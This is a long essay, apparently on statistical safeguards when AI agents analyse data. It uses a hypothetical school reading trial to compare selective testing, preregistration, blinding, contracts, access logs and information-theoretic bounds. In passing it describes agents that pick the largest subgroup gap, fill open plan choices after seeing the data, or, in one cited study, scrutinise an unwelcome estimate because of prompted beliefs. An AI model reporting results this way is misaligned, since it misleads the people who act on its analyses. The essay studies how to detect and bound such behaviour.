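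Rubin (2024), in *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated*, goes further. He imagines a researcher who looks at 100 correlations and tests only the largest, as the reading agent does with fewer options. According to Rubin, the false-positive rate is still 5% as long as the researcher makes a claim only about that one correlation, because the rate refers to an imaginary long run in which the researcher tests this pair of variables every time. In his view, a correction is necessary only if the researcher uses the result to make a joint claim that a significant result for any of the 100 would have supported.

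In *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, Rubin (2026) calls this the formal inference approach. Its rival is the philosopher Deborah Mayo's error statistical approach, which assigns the error rate to the whole procedure, including the search. Rubin argues that applying the error rate for a set of tests to one test in the set is a fallacy of division. If officials test 20 athletes for drugs and announce only the positive result, testing the other 19 has not made that athlete's test less accurate.

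In the reading trial, Rubin is right about the error rate for Year 5 boys. If the programme does nothing, agent B picks Year 5 boys in a tenth of trials and gets p ≤ 0.05 in 40.1% of those. It therefore wrongly reports an effect on Year 5 boys in about 4% of all trials, which is within the 5% that Rubin defends. But it wrongly reports an effect on *some* subgroup in 40.1% of all trials. A report about Year 5 boys also comes only from the tenth of trials in which B chose them, where the error rate is 40.1%.

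Mayo replies, in a passage Rubin quotes, that judging how well a procedure tested one hypothesis requires looking at all the hypotheses it could have put forward. For the district, that is the stronger position. The district asked what the programme did, not about Year 5 boys in particular, and will act on whatever the agent reports, so it needs to know how often such an agent reports an effect that isn't there.

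The wording of the claim matters too. Rubin gives the example of researchers who test for a sex difference in several European countries and report only France. In his view, this may bias a claim about Europe but not one about France. He would accept p = 0.03 in a report that mentions only Year 5 boys. But he would require a correction if the district announced that its reading programme works and would have announced the same after a gain in any subgroup. He accepts that selective reporting can lead people to wrong theories even when it doesn't change the error rate, and he recommends open data and robustness checks.

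The remaining dispute is about which tests belong together. *When to Adjust for Multiple Testing* describes researchers who run new tests on published data and wonder whether to count the tests that others ran before them. In a comment on one of Mayo's blog posts, the statistician Stephen Senn notes that convention requires a correction if he compares eight antifungal treatments with a control in one experiment, but not if he runs a separate experiment for each. He calls this "just mad". The boundary would be even harder to draw for an agent that analyses hundreds of files for one client.

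Rubin points out that people who search until they find something would need a different number of tests in each sample, so the number they needed in one sample does not give the error rate of the search. He attributes the same point to Mayo. They disagree about whether that rate matters, but neither believes that a count of runs on one dataset can give that rate.

### Only the observed data

The likelihood principle would make the question irrelevant. It states that all the evidence the data provide about an unknown quantity lies in the likelihood, the probability of the observed data under each possible value of that quantity, so data that did not occur have no role. Agents A and B have the same 40 scores for Year 5 boys, so on this principle they have the same evidence about the programme's effect on those boys, whatever either would have done with other scores.

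*The Contribution of Bayesian Methods in Solving the Paradoxes of Classical Statistical Tests in Biomedical Research* raises a related objection to corrections. A variable may be significant if researchers test five variables but not if they test 20, even though its own data are the same. Bayesian methods avoid this by combining the likelihood with a prior, which describes how plausible each value was beforehand.

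Gelman and Loken try this approach on Bem's result. With a flat prior, under which every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible, the probability that the students' true rate is above 50% is over 99%. They consider a flat prior unsuitable here because earlier attempts to demonstrate precognition had not been very successful. In the reading trial, a flat prior for the effect on Year 5 boys would give a probability of nearly 99% that the programme helps them, so it would hide the problem as well as the p-value does.

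They also insist that a Bayesian analysis should use all the data, not only the comparison that the researchers highlight. This is the best answer to the likelihood argument because it accepts the likelihood principle and applies it. Someone who has all ten differences can ignore the selection rule, since it adds nothing to the scores. But for a reader who has only the report, the data are that an agent chose Year 5 boys and found a gap of 7.1 points. The probability of receiving such a report from a useless programme depends on how the agent chooses, so this reader's likelihood must include the selection rule.

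Mayo rejects the principle itself. *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (2025) sets out her idea of severity, which is that a test supports a claim only to the extent that the test would probably have exposed the claim if it were false. If the programme does nothing, agent A correctly reports no effect in 95% of trials, while agent B does so in 60%. The same 7.1 points therefore give less support when they come from B.

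In *Gelman recognizes his error-statistical (Bayesian) foundations*, Mayo writes that she doesn't see "the magic by which a concern for multiple testing disappears" in a Bayesian analysis, unless one assumes a prior that accounts for it. She doesn't object to using background knowledge, but she would report the test's properties first and then let that knowledge challenge the conclusion.

The two sides disagree about whether evidence includes the reliability of the method that produced it, a dispute much older than AI agents. Rubin quotes Mayo and the statistician David Cox, who place John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes on one side and William Whewell and Charles Peirce on the other. For those who accept the likelihood principle, the ten differences in entry 2 are essential, but the number of tests in the reading agent's log is irrelevant.

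### Modelling every comparison at once

In 2012, Gelman, Jennifer Hill and Masanao Yajima published one of the best-known arguments against worrying about multiple comparisons. In the blog post, Gelman lists that paper next to the forking-paths paper as one of "life's horrible ironies" and does not try to reconcile the two. The first commenter suggested that the 2012 paper's title should have included the condition that the analyst uses multilevel modelling.

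A multilevel model estimates all the subgroup effects together and pulls each one towards their average, more strongly when the estimates are noisy and the true effects seem to vary little. A correction for multiple comparisons instead leaves the estimate for Year 5 boys at 7.1 points and raises the standard of evidence for calling it an effect.

A rough version of the calculation needs only the ten differences in entry 2, which have a variance of 11.9. Chance alone would produce a variance of about 10, the square of the standard error, so about 1.9 remains for real differences between subgroups. The model therefore keeps 1.9/11.9, or 16%, of each subgroup's distance from the average. The estimate for Year 5 boys falls from 7.1 points to about 1.2.

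If agents A and B both used this model and reported all ten estimates, their reports would be the same, and it would no longer matter that B would have picked a different subgroup if the data had been different. In *Forking paths come from choices in data processing*, Gelman recommends presenting all the relevant comparisons, ideally in a multilevel model, rather than preregistering a single comparison or correcting the most extreme one. His two papers are therefore compatible, because multiple comparisons are much less of a problem for someone who models them all than for someone who picks one out.

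Gelman and Loken acknowledge that the practical difficulties are not trivial, and that the results can be sensitive to the model's assumptions when there are few comparisons, as there are here with ten subgroups. The variance of 1.9 is a rough estimate. If the real figure were 10, the model would keep half of each distance and put the effect on Year 5 boys at about 3.6 points. An agent that could foresee this would also have to choose between sets of assumptions.

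Someone also has to decide which comparisons are relevant. The reading file has one outcome and ten subgroups, so a single model can cover them. If the agent had also chosen between comprehension and reading speed as the outcome, or dropped pupils with low attendance after seeing a chart, the model would need to include those alternatives. But the run log would contain no numbers for them.

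## The case for fixing the analysis before the agent sees the data

Nobody can tell agent A from agent B by their run logs, because the two differ only in what they would have done with other scores. Preregistration avoids this problem. If the district fixes the analysis before anyone has seen a score, the selection rule φ(y) gives the same analysis for every dataset, so readers don't have to work out how the agent would have analyzed different scores.

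Call the planned analysis a and its p-value p_a. The agent chose a before any contact with the data, so the fact that it chose a carries no information about how the scores turned out:

Pr(p_a ≤ α | the agent chose a) = Pr(p_a ≤ α) ≤ α

As long as the planned test is valid and the agent reports its result, the false-positive rate is at most 5%. This holds even if the agent considered fifty analyses in its reasoning, left no record of the 49 it rejected, and hoped that the programme would look good. Readers therefore don't need to see the reasoning trace or decide whether to believe it.

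### A plan with a date

For the reading trial, a short plan would be enough:

- Outcome: reading score at the end of the year.
- Sample: all Year 5 boys, with no exclusions.
- Test: two-sided t-test of programme pupils against the others.
- Verdict: report an effect if p ≤ 0.05.
- Everything else: report as exploratory.

The district would send this plan to a registry, an outside website that keeps a dated copy, before giving the agent the scores. A reader could later compare the report with the plan line by line.

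A plan written in advance can easily leave something out. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Michelle Vaccaro sorts the open choices into seven categories: the agent, its tools and environment, the prompt, the experimental design, the processing of responses, the analysis and the reporting. Her paper concerns experiments run *on* AI agents, but her entries on analysis apply almost unchanged to an agent that analyses data. They include the definition of the outcome, the statistical test, the control variables and the rule for outliers. Her entry on choosing a model is also relevant, because a district could give the same file to three models and keep the report it liked best, and the run log for that report would not show the other two runs.

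Vaccaro also responds to economists who study language models and who doubted that preregistration helps much when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. She replies that low costs make it more necessary, because expense no longer limits the search through alternatives. The search takes even less time and money for an agent that chooses its analysis from a summary table, since it doesn't have to run the analyses it rejects.

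How much readers can trust the date on an analysis plan depends on who keeps the record. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a study of AI agents with 30,820 scored tasks, the researchers stored their plan in the project's own code repository before generating any of the results it covered. They acknowledge that this is weaker than external registration, because the timestamp depends on the repository's history and no third party confirms it.

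### Contracts for analyses and studies

Many people who ask an AI for an analysis have never heard of a registry. Ashton designed her "analysis contract" for them, with companies, health plans and education agencies in mind. One of the three failures she describes is "invisible forking", in which an analyst sees each new specification from an AI assistant as an improvement on the last. Her invented example is a health insurer that began requiring approval for certain scans and wanted to know whether unnecessary scans had fallen.

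| Specification | Estimated reduction | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Compare before and after | 3% | Not significant |
| Add controls for age and sex | 5% | 0.08 |
| Leave out emergency scans | 7% | 0.03 |
| Keep only continuously enrolled members | 9% | 0.01 |

The team reports the last row. Each step is defensible, and leaving out emergency scans is clearly sensible because they didn't need approval. A careful analyst might have left them out from the start. The p-value of 0.01 is misleading because the team made these decisions after seeing how the estimate moved. A run log would show all four analyses here, but an agent that had first seen a table of scans by type and membership could have run only the last one.

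The contract requires the analyst to do three things before the AI runs the analysis: write down what the method requires of the data, check the dataset against that list, and then commit to one main specification and specify which findings would make the result untrustworthy. In the insurer's case, the third condition would have meant choosing a row of the table before any of the numbers existed.

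Meeting the second condition can show the analyst the result before they choose the main specification. For a method that compares how two groups change over time, Ashton's most important check is a plot of each group's outcome. If the plot includes the period after the policy began, it shows roughly what the policy did. In the reading trial, the equivalent plot would show much the same information as entry 2 of the log. The analyst could avoid seeing the result early by writing the third condition first, or by plotting only the years before the policy, which is enough to check whether the groups were already diverging. Ashton has not tested the contract in the field. She expects people to reinterpret their commitments when a favourable result is at stake, so she wants a reviewer who doesn't answer to the sponsor of the analysis.

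*What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (Waks and Glocker, 2026) describes a "study contract", a structured file with eight parts that a person, rather than the agent, approves before the agent starts. The contract is meant for computational research in general, but it fits the reading trial well.

| Part of the contract | In the reading trial |
|---|---|
| Question and scope of the claim | Did the programme raise scores among Year 5 boys in this district? |
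| Data | The file of 400 pupils, identified by its hash |
| Arms | Programme; usual lessons |
| Metrics and decision rules | Reading score; effect if p ≤ 0.05 |
| Expected runs | One test |
| Required evidence | Script, output, number of pupils in each group |
| Approval | Signed by the district's head of research |
| Adaptation policy | If a score is missing, leave out that pupil and report the number |

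The software computes a hash of the approved contract, so any later change to it cancels the approval. The agent can propose a new version but can't approve it. The contract also lists the expected runs, so failed runs can't be left out of the final account. If the contract lists 24 runs and 20 succeed, the account must still cover all 24.

Waks and Glocker observe that when a plan leaves something open, the agent can fill the gap after seeing the data, without falsifying anything. They also show that such gaps are hard to notice afterwards. They made eight study packages with one fault each and gave them to 18 language models that had not seen the contracts. When a package contradicted itself, for example because two groups had received unequal resources, between 16 and 18 of the models flagged it. Only two flagged a package that never declared how the data were split, and one flagged a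 package with a required metric missing. The models had instructions to abstain if they lacked information, and none called a faulty package clean.

A simple program that compared each package with its contract caught all eight faults. This was a much easier task, since the program had the approved contract and the right rule for each fault, so the result doesn't show that programs are better reviewers than models. It does fit what Waks and Glocker argue, that nobody can judge compliance from the package alone because the same package can comply with one contract and breach another.

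### Blind analysis

A plan written before any contact with the data can go wrong because the data contain surprises. Blind analysis lets the analyst work with the data while the answer stays hidden. *Flexible Yet Fair*, a post on the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles, describes a minimum arrangement in which a data manager blinds the data and an analyst designs the analysis. The manager reveals the result only when the analysis is final.

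Physicists have used blind analysis for decades. In 1932, Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass without knowing one of the angles in his apparatus. *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* recounts that he measured that angle accurately only when he was ready to publish. Luis Alvarez later suggested a blind analysis to a group that claimed to have found free quarks. According to *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016), the group published no further results on free quarks.

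Blinding is meant to stop researchers from looking for errors only when a result is unexpected. *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes experimenters who compare their result with the accepted value, look for a bug if the two disagree, and stop looking once they agree. Bugs that push a result towards the expected value therefore stay in. The agent that Miao and colleagues prompted with pro-immigration beliefs treated its negative estimate in much the same way.

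KTeV, a particle physics experiment, used a method that would have made this harder. Its software showed the analysts only a disguised result, which *The Physics of the B Factories* (2014) gives as

hidden value = (+1 or −1) × true value + c

A random number generator picked the sign and the constant c, and the analysts knew neither. They could see that a correction changed the result, but not in which direction. An agent in that position can't reject a model for producing a negative estimate, because it doesn't know which estimates are negative.

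A single offset would not be enough for the reading trial. With a sign of −1 and a constant of 4, the gap for Year 5 boys would become −3.1 and the other nine would lie between 0.7 and 8.1, so Year 5 boys would still stand out. Each subgroup would need its own sign and constant. Physicists also don't use hidden offsets for significance tests, as *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) points out. Scrambling the programme labels works better here:

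1. The district's data manager copies the file and, within each subgroup, randomly reassigns the 20 "programme" labels among the 40 pupils.
2. The agent receives only the copy. It can check for missing scores and odd values, print any table it likes, and write and debug its code.
3. The agent submits its final script, and the data manager sends a hash of it to the journal.
4. The data manager runs the script once on the real file.

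Suppose the largest gap in the scrambled copy is −5.3 points, among Year 2 girls, and the agent, as usual, chooses to test the largest gap. On the real file, its script finds a difference of 1.2 points in that group, well within what chance would produce. The agent still picks the largest gap it sees, but this no longer biases the result.

The lottery provides the protection. If the programme has no effect, every pupil would have had the same score with or without it, and only the lottery decided who got which label. The agent has seen all the scores but not the lottery's results, so the real labels are still a random draw whichever subgroup it picks. A test that compares the real difference with the differences from other possible draws will therefore produce a false positive in at most 5% of trials. This lets the agent examine the scores in detail, which preregistration forbids.

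Blinding fails if the hidden result becomes visible to the analyst, and *The Physics of the B Factories* warns that figures and tables could reveal it by accident. An agent could learn the result from a codebook that lists average scores by group, or from the original file if the agent's shell could reach it. *Precision measurements of muonium and muonic helium hyperfine structure at J-PARC* (2025) reports that the team encrypted its secret offsets and barred both the writer of the blinding program and the holder of the password from doing the analysis.

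### How closely people keep to their plans

MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015), a psychologist and a Nobel laureate in physics, proposed blind analysis for other sciences and wanted researchers to test how well blinding and preregistration work. A later project compared the two. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Many-Analysts Approach to the Relation Between Religiosity and Well-being* describes how 120 teams analysed the same survey of 10,535 people in 24 countries. Of these teams, 61 preregistered their analysis and 59 planned it on a blinded version of the data. All had to submit their plan before they received the real data.

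*Comparing Analysis Blinding With Preregistration in the Many-Analysts Religion Project* reports that the estimated probability of a team departing from its plan was 38% with preregistration and 20% with blinding. The Bayes factor for fewer departures with blinding was 71.40, meaning the data were about 71 times as probable under that hypothesis as under the competing one. The differences were largest for choices that are hard to make without seeing the data. Of the eleven teams that changed their rules for excluding participants, ten had preregistered, as had eight of the nine that changed how they measured religiosity, the explanatory variable. Both methods took about the same amount of time.

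These figures count departures that the teams reported themselves, in a project whose organisers had published their own plan and were watching for departures. Ordinary studies could well do worse. The figures also come from human teams, and an agent's departures should be easier to catch because its plan can be a finished script. If the hash of the script it ran matches the hash in the registry, the agent followed the plan. The run log is far more useful when there is a registered plan to compare it with.

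Some departures from a fixed analysis are justified. According to *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses*, the unwritten rule in physics is to change nothing after unblinding unless people would think you stupid not to. It gives the example of a dark matter search in which every candidate appeared at midnight between the first Saturday and Sunday of the month. *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023) discusses a case in which physicists seem to have known their analysis was wrong but published it anyway because they had done it blind. Klein and Roodman had advised against this in the standard review of the method.

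In the reading trial, the agent might run its planned test and find that three Year 5 boys have a score of 999, the school's code for "absent". It should treat those scores as missing and report the planned result, the corrected result and the reason for the change, which readers can check in the file. Readers should be more suspicious if the agent chooses a new outcome, because the old result may have prompted the choice. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* discloses a departure of this kind, in which the researchers picked a new statistic for one hypothesis after they saw an effect reverse.

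Researchers can plan for some surprises. Vaccaro's template allows staged plans with rules such as "if accuracy is below 20%, lengthen the context". Waks and Glocker's adaptation policy has the same purpose, although their software so far handles little more than retries. Rubin's objection to registering rules that react to the data applies here, but a written rule is at least a known selection rule. The district could run the written rule on thousands of scrambled copies of the file and count how often it yields a reported effect. Nobody can do that with a rule that exists only in the agent's weights and in reasoning it hasn't written yet.

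### Vague plans and missed discoveries

A plan limits the agent only as far as the plan is specific. If the district's plan promised to test "boys", the agent could still choose among five subgroups after seeing the table, which would raise its false-positive rate from 5% to 22.6%. The plan's date would still be genuine, and the report would still match the plan. The best defence is to register code that runs from start to finish, because a script can't run until somebody has specified the sample and the test. Writing such a script used to be tedious, but an agent can do it in minutes.

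A more serious objection is that a fixed plan limits exploration. The district asked what the programme did. If the agent had planned to compare all 400 pupils and followed that plan strictly, it would have reported a difference of 0.1 points and stopped. If the programme really does help Year 5 boys, the report would then have left out the most useful finding in the data.

Under preregistration, the agent can still report the gap among Year 5 boys, provided it labels the finding exploratory, keeps the planned comparison as its main result and doesn't claim that p = 0.03 has its usual meaning. The district can then name Year 5 boys in a plan for next year's pupils, and that test would have a false-positive rate of 5%. Vaccaro argues that a surprising result is more credible when researchers label it exploratory and then confirm it than when they present it as something they had predicted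 all along. Confirming the result this way takes another year. The district could get an answer sooner by letting the agent explore part of the file and test on the rest, but the explored part can't count towards the final result, and smaller groups make real effects harder to detect.

### Showing that the plan came first

Vaccaro's seventh category includes pilot studies that researchers never disclose. An analyst can explore the data first and register the winning analysis afterwards. The reading agent could do this in one session. It could print the ten differences, write a plan to test Year 5 boys, send the plan to a registry to get an authentic timestamp, and run the test a minute later.

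An access log adds the timestamp that matters, which is when the agent first saw the data. The reading agent's log would show the table of ten differences entering its context before it wrote the plan, while the preregistered agent's log would show the plan before the table. In Vaccaro's template, researchers attest that they have not begun to collect data, but she concedes that this doesn't guarantee compliance. With an access log, a reader can check the order of events for the agent instead of relying on an attestation.

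The log would have to start when the agent first accesses the data, and it would miss any session that someone ran without the recorder and any look that the district's staff took at the data before writing the plan. Withholding the data prevents most of this unrecorded access. In the religion project, the organisers withheld the real data until each team had submitted its plan, so the order did not depend on the teams' honesty. A school district's data manager could likewise release new test scores only after the registry confirms that it has received the plan. A public dataset can't be withheld, and the model may already have been trained on it.

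## The case for bounding hidden choices mathematically

A district that has already given its agent the scores can no longer register a plan or scramble the programme labels, and it can't recover the agent's selection rule, φ(y), from the run log. But some results in statistics and computer science hold for every selection rule, so the district doesn't need to know which one the agent followed. These results bound either the set of analyses the agent could have chosen from or how much it could have learned about the data. The analysis it reports must then meet a higher standard of evidence.

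### Limiting the menu

Berk, Brown and colleagues (2013), in *Valid post-selection inference*, showed how to make a test valid no matter how the analyst chose it. They had in mind statisticians who drop a variable from a regression after looking at a plot, or because collecting it no longer seems worth the cost. Such choices leave as little trace as the ones an agent makes in its reasoning.

Suppose the menu contains m analyses with test statistics t₁ to tₘ. Whatever rule the agent follows, it picks one of them, so for every dataset

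|t of the chosen analysis| ≤ the largest of |t₁|, …, |tₘ|

The next step is to find the critical value K that the largest of the m statistics would exceed in only 5% of datasets if there were no effect. The chosen statistic can't exceed K more often than the largest one does, so its false-positive rate is at most 5%. Berk and colleagues call this inequality possibly "trivial but not immediately obvious".

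A simple way to get close to K is to divide the 5% equally among the analyses, which is called a Bonferroni correction. With ten subgroups, p must be below 0.005. The reading agent's p = 0.03 fails, and its gap of 7.1 points would have had to be about nine to pass.

This answers Gelman and Loken's concern. Berk and colleagues also accept that an analyst who improvises has a procedure specified only for the observed data, but their protection is the same whatever the analyst would have done with other data. It therefore covers peeks that the analyst never reports.

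This approach gives every agent the correction that the worst one needs. Agent A always tests Year 5 boys and needs no correction, but it gets the same one as Agent B, which tests the largest difference and needs the full correction. Berk and colleagues call B's behaviour "significance hunting" and show that it reaches their limit exactly. *Valid Post-selection Inference in Assumption-lean Linear Regression* (2018) proves that any method valid for all selection rules must cover every analysis on the menu simultaneously. A method could therefore be more lenient only if it used some knowledge of the selection rule.

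The stricter threshold makes real effects in small groups much harder to detect. If the programme really raised Year 5 boys' scores by 7 points, a planned test would detect the effect about 60% of the time, but just over a quarter of the time at the stricter threshold.

The critical value grows slowly with the menu, however. The table treats the standard error of 3.2 points as known.

| Analyses on the menu | p must be below | Smallest gap that counts, 20 pupils against 20 |
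|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 6.2 points |
| 10 | 0.005 | 8.9 points |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 11.0 points |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 12.8 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000005 | 17.2 points |

If the analyses overlap, the correction can be smaller than the table suggests. In a regression with ten explanatory variables, an analyst can include or leave out each one, which gives 1,023 models and 5,120 coefficients to test. In large samples, K for all 5,120 tests lies between 2.80 and 4.28, compared with 1.96 for one planned test. The lower figure applies if the variables are unrelated. The upper figure comes from an older method by Henry Scheffé, which covers every weighted combination of the variables. Berk and colleagues prove that for d variables, K grows at a rate between √(2 ln d) and √d.

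Someone has to define the menu without using the outcome. The reading agent could look at the school years, the sexes and the number of pupils in each subgroup. It could remove a subgroup from the menu because it was too small, but not because its scores looked uninteresting.

The district could list the allowed analyses in advance, such as "any of the ten subgroups, reading score, no exclusions", and let the agent choose among them. This requires less than preregistration, and it makes the run log useful again, because readers can check that the test in entry 3 was on the list. If the agent drops pupils with low attendance, its analysis is not on the list and the guarantee no longer applies. It would be very hard to write a list that includes every exclusion, outcome and control variable an agent might think of.

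### Limiting the average error

The number of available analyses is a crude measure of an agent's freedom, because an agent with ten options may barely use them. Russo and Zou (2016), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, measure how strongly the choice of analysis depends on chance variation in the results.

Let X₁ to Xₘ be the results the agent could report, which here are the ten differences. Let μ₁ to μₘ be the averages they would have over many repetitions of the trial, and let C be the agent's choice. The bias is the average amount by which the reported result, X_C, differs from its true value, μ_C. The theorem is

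|E[X_C − μ_C]| ≤ σ√(2 I(C; X))

Here σ is the standard error of each result, and the theorem assumes that extreme results are no more common than in a normal distribution with that spread. I(C; X) is the mutual information between the choice and the candidate results. It measures how much someone could learn about the results from knowing the choice, and it is zero if the two are unrelated.

If an agent always reports the largest gain, and each of the ten subgroups is equally likely to have it, the mutual information is ln 10, or 2.30. The limit is then √(2 × 2.30) = 2.15 standard errors, or 6.8 points. The true figure is lower, because the largest of ten independent standard normal numbers is 1.54 on average. A useless programme would therefore appear to raise scores by an average of 4.9 points in its best subgroup. Russo and Zou note that the limit and the true figure converge as the number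 of options grows.

The theorem also separates harmful ways of looking at data from harmless ones.

| How the agent chooses among the ten subgroups | Mutual information | Limit on the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing any scores | 0 | 0 |
| The largest spread of scores within the programme and comparison groups | 0 | 0 |
| At random from the three largest gains | 1.20 | 4.9 points |
| The largest gain, if the same subgroup has it 90% of the time | 0.54 | 3.3 points |
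| The largest gain, if all ten are equally likely to have it | 2.30 | 6.8 points |

The second row is surprising, since that agent studies the scores closely before it chooses. But if scores follow a normal distribution, the spread within a group carries no information about its average, so choosing by spread doesn't favour groups whose averages look good by chance. Russo and Zou make this point about biologists who discard markers that hardly vary and then test the rest. In the fourth row, the programme has a large, real effect on one subgroup. The agent nearly always chooses that subgroup, so chance has little influence on the choice.

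Only someone who knows the selection rule can fill in most of this table. Without it, the district has to assume the last row. The theorem also limits the average error of an estimate, not the false-positive rate. For that, Russo and Zou have a second result, which states that the probability of a p-value below ε is at most

ε + √(I / ln(1/2ε))

With ε = 0.05 and I = 2.30, the formula gives 1.05. A probability can't exceed 1, so this doesn't limit the false-positive rate. Even if the agent's choice had a mutual information of just 0.01, the formula would still allow a false-positive rate of up to 12%.

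### Counting bits

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives a result that works for p-values, based on counting the different messages about the data that the agent could have received.

Suppose the district's data manager keeps the scores and lets the agent ask five yes-or-no questions about them. The agent can base each question on the earlier answers. It then names one analysis, which the data manager runs.

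1. The model's weights, its instructions and its random seed don't depend on the scores. The agent's behaviour therefore depends on the scores only through the five answers.
2. Five yes-or-no answers can form 2⁵ = 32 different sequences.
3. Each sequence leads to one analysis, so the agent could have named at most 32 analyses.
4. If the programme has no effect, each of these has a probability of at most 0.05/32 of giving p ≤ 0.05/32.
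5. The probability that any of them does so is at most 32 × 0.05/32 = 0.05.

After receiving b bits from the data, the agent should test at α/2ᵇ. For five bits and α = 0.05, the threshold is 0.0016. Even a single yes-or-no answer, which is one bit, would lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.025, so a result with p = 0.03 would fail.

The argument limits the menu of analyses without anyone listing them. The 32 analyses could include exclusions and outcomes that nobody at the district had thought of. The threshold would stay the same even if the agent weighed thousands of alternatives in its reasoning and recorded none of them.

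Dwork and colleagues then generalise this with max-information, the logarithm of the largest factor by which the agent's information could make any dataset more probable. If max-information is k bits, a mistake that would have probability β in an analysis fixed in advance has probability at most 2ᵏβ in the analysis the agent chooses. Mutual information doesn't give this bound because it is an average, which can be low even if the choice occasionally depends heavily on the data. Max-information also adds up over a session, so an agent that gets 3 bits from one step and 2 from the next has at most 5. Dwork and colleagues use a slightly relaxed version, in which these limits include a small allowance for failure.

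Max-information also covers answers with random noise added. Differential privacy is a standard for adding enough noise that no individual's record has much influence on the answer. Smaller values of its parameter ε mean more noise. For n people, the max-information is at most 1.44εn bits, so 400 pupils and ε = 0.01 give at most 5.8 bits. On a 100-point test, however, one pupil can shift the average of a group of 20 by 5 points, and the usual method would add noise of around 500 points to each average. Differential privacy is better suited to datasets with far more people in each group.

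### What an access log adds

An agent can compare, combine and reinterpret what it has received, but its reasoning can't produce new information about the scores. Russo and Zou model this as a chain where the data determine what the analyst sees, and the analyst's choice depends only on that. The choice then can't carry more information about the results than the material the analyst saw. They suggest giving an analyst an information budget, set in advance based on the size of the dataset and the acceptable bias. Each answer uses some of the budget, and the analysis stops when none is left.

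Unlike a count of runs, an access log can support a limit on the false-positive rate, so it is the record such a budget needs. Agents A and B have the same access log and the same run log, so neither log shows which of them the district hired. But A, B and every other agent that received the same information could have responded to it in only a limited number of ways.

The limit holds only if the log covers every channel, including pasted rows, charts, codebooks and even error messages, since an error about a missing score reveals something about the data. The count must also include messages that the agent could have received but didn't. If the data manager replies "nothing unusual" to most requests but would have sent a full table in some cases, those tables count. The simplest solution is therefore to fix the format and the number of answers before the session starts.

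The bound also assumes that the agent has not seen the data before, either in training or in notes from an earlier session. A user who has seen the scores could also reveal something about them by adding "try the older boys" to the request. If someone runs the agent ten times in separate five-bit sessions and keeps the best report, the menu is ten times as large, which adds about 3.3 bits.

Even a perfect access log may be of little use if it contains an ordinary table. Entry 2 of the reading agent's log has ten numbers. If each could take about 1,000 values, from −51.2 to 51.1 in steps of 0.1, it carries 10 bits, and the table carries 100. The threshold becomes

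0.05 / 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁻³²

To reach it, the gap among Year 5 boys would have to be about 37 points on a test where individual scores have a standard deviation of 10. No reading programme has an effect that large. The calculation allows for an agent that has a different analysis ready for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible tables and would switch tests because a single difference was 2.0 instead of 2.1. Real agents are surely much less sensitive, but nobody can prove that from an access log.

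With 40,000 pupils, the same table would require a gap of only 3.7 points. A declared menu would help more than the extra data, because an agent restricted to ten subgroups has only ten analyses to choose from, however much it has read. The threshold is then 0.005 even after 100 bits. The district can use whichever limit is less strict, as long as it has met that limit's conditions.

### A holdout that can answer many questions

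If an ordinary table reveals too much, the data manager can give the agent part of the data to explore freely and restrict access to the rest, called the holdout. Normally an analyst may use the holdout only once, because each result can influence the next analysis.

Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, summarise how much error reusing a test set can introduce. If researchers design t models in advance and test them all on the same N examples, the largest error in measured accuracy grows roughly as √(ln t / N). With 10,000 models and 10,000 examples, that is about 3 percentage points. If they see each result before designing the next model, the error can grow as √(t/N), which is 100 percentage points in the same case, even though the log would contain 10,000 runs either way.

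The reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues avoids this by revealing very little about its data each time it is used. Their main algorithm, Thresholdout, works with any average of values between 0 and 1, such as the share of cases a model classifies correctly.

1. The analyst proposes a quantity. The algorithm computes it on both the training data, which the analyst can see, and the holdout.
2. It compares the gap between the two figures with a threshold, such as 0.04, plus a little random noise.
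3. If the gap is smaller, the algorithm returns the training figure. The analyst could already work that out, so the only news is that it holds up.
4. If the gap is larger, the algorithm returns the holdout figure with noise added. It also subtracts one from a budget and draws new noise for the threshold.
5. When the budget reaches zero, the algorithm stops answering.

Only ideas that fail count against the analyst's limit. The algorithm can answer a number of questions that grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided that the number of failures grows no faster than the square of that size.

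To test the algorithm, Dwork and colleagues generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random variables and a random label of +1 or −1, so no method could predict the labels correctly more than 50% of the time. They put half of the records in the holdout. A simulated analyst picked the variables that correlated most strongly with the label in the training data, kept those whose correlation in the holdout had the same sign and was also large enough, and combined them into a simple classifier.

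With an ordinary holdout and 500 selected variables, the classifier's accuracy appeared to be over 63% on both halves of the data. The holdout seemed to confirm the training result, but the analyst had also used the holdout to choose the variables. When the analyst had to use Thresholdout instead, the reported accuracy was a valid estimate of the true accuracy, though it could be off by up to 4 percentage points because the algorithm repeats the training figure whenever it is that close to the holdout figure.

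The reading trial is too small for this. Suppose the agent may ask ten questions, and the averages must be accurate to within 5 points on a 100-point scale, with 95% confidence. Even without the theorem's unspecified constant, the formula requires over 2,000 pupils in the holdout.

A second algorithm, SparseValidate, accepts any yes-or-no question about the holdout, which could include whether a test is significant. It limits both the number of questions and the number of "yes" answers. If an analyst asks 50 questions and at most two get a "yes", only 1,276 sequences of answers are possible. Because nearly all the answers are "no", together they reveal at most about 10 bits of information instead of 50.

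### Describing only the final analysis

One can also ignore everything the agent saw and count the bits needed to describe what it finally did. Arora and Zhang developed this approach for image classifiers. Tens of thousands of papers have used the same test images from the ImageNet collection, and nobody has a log of what researchers learned from them.

"Rip van Winkle's Razor" defines a model's description length as the smallest number of bits that would let a certain referee reproduce the model. The referee has been asleep since the test set was created, and so knows everything the field knew then and nothing discovered since. Because the referee can't have learned anything from the test set, any influence the test set had on the model must pass through the description. A description of k bits can specify at most 2ᵏ models, so the error from overfitting to N test examples is at most about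 √(k/N), up to a small constant.

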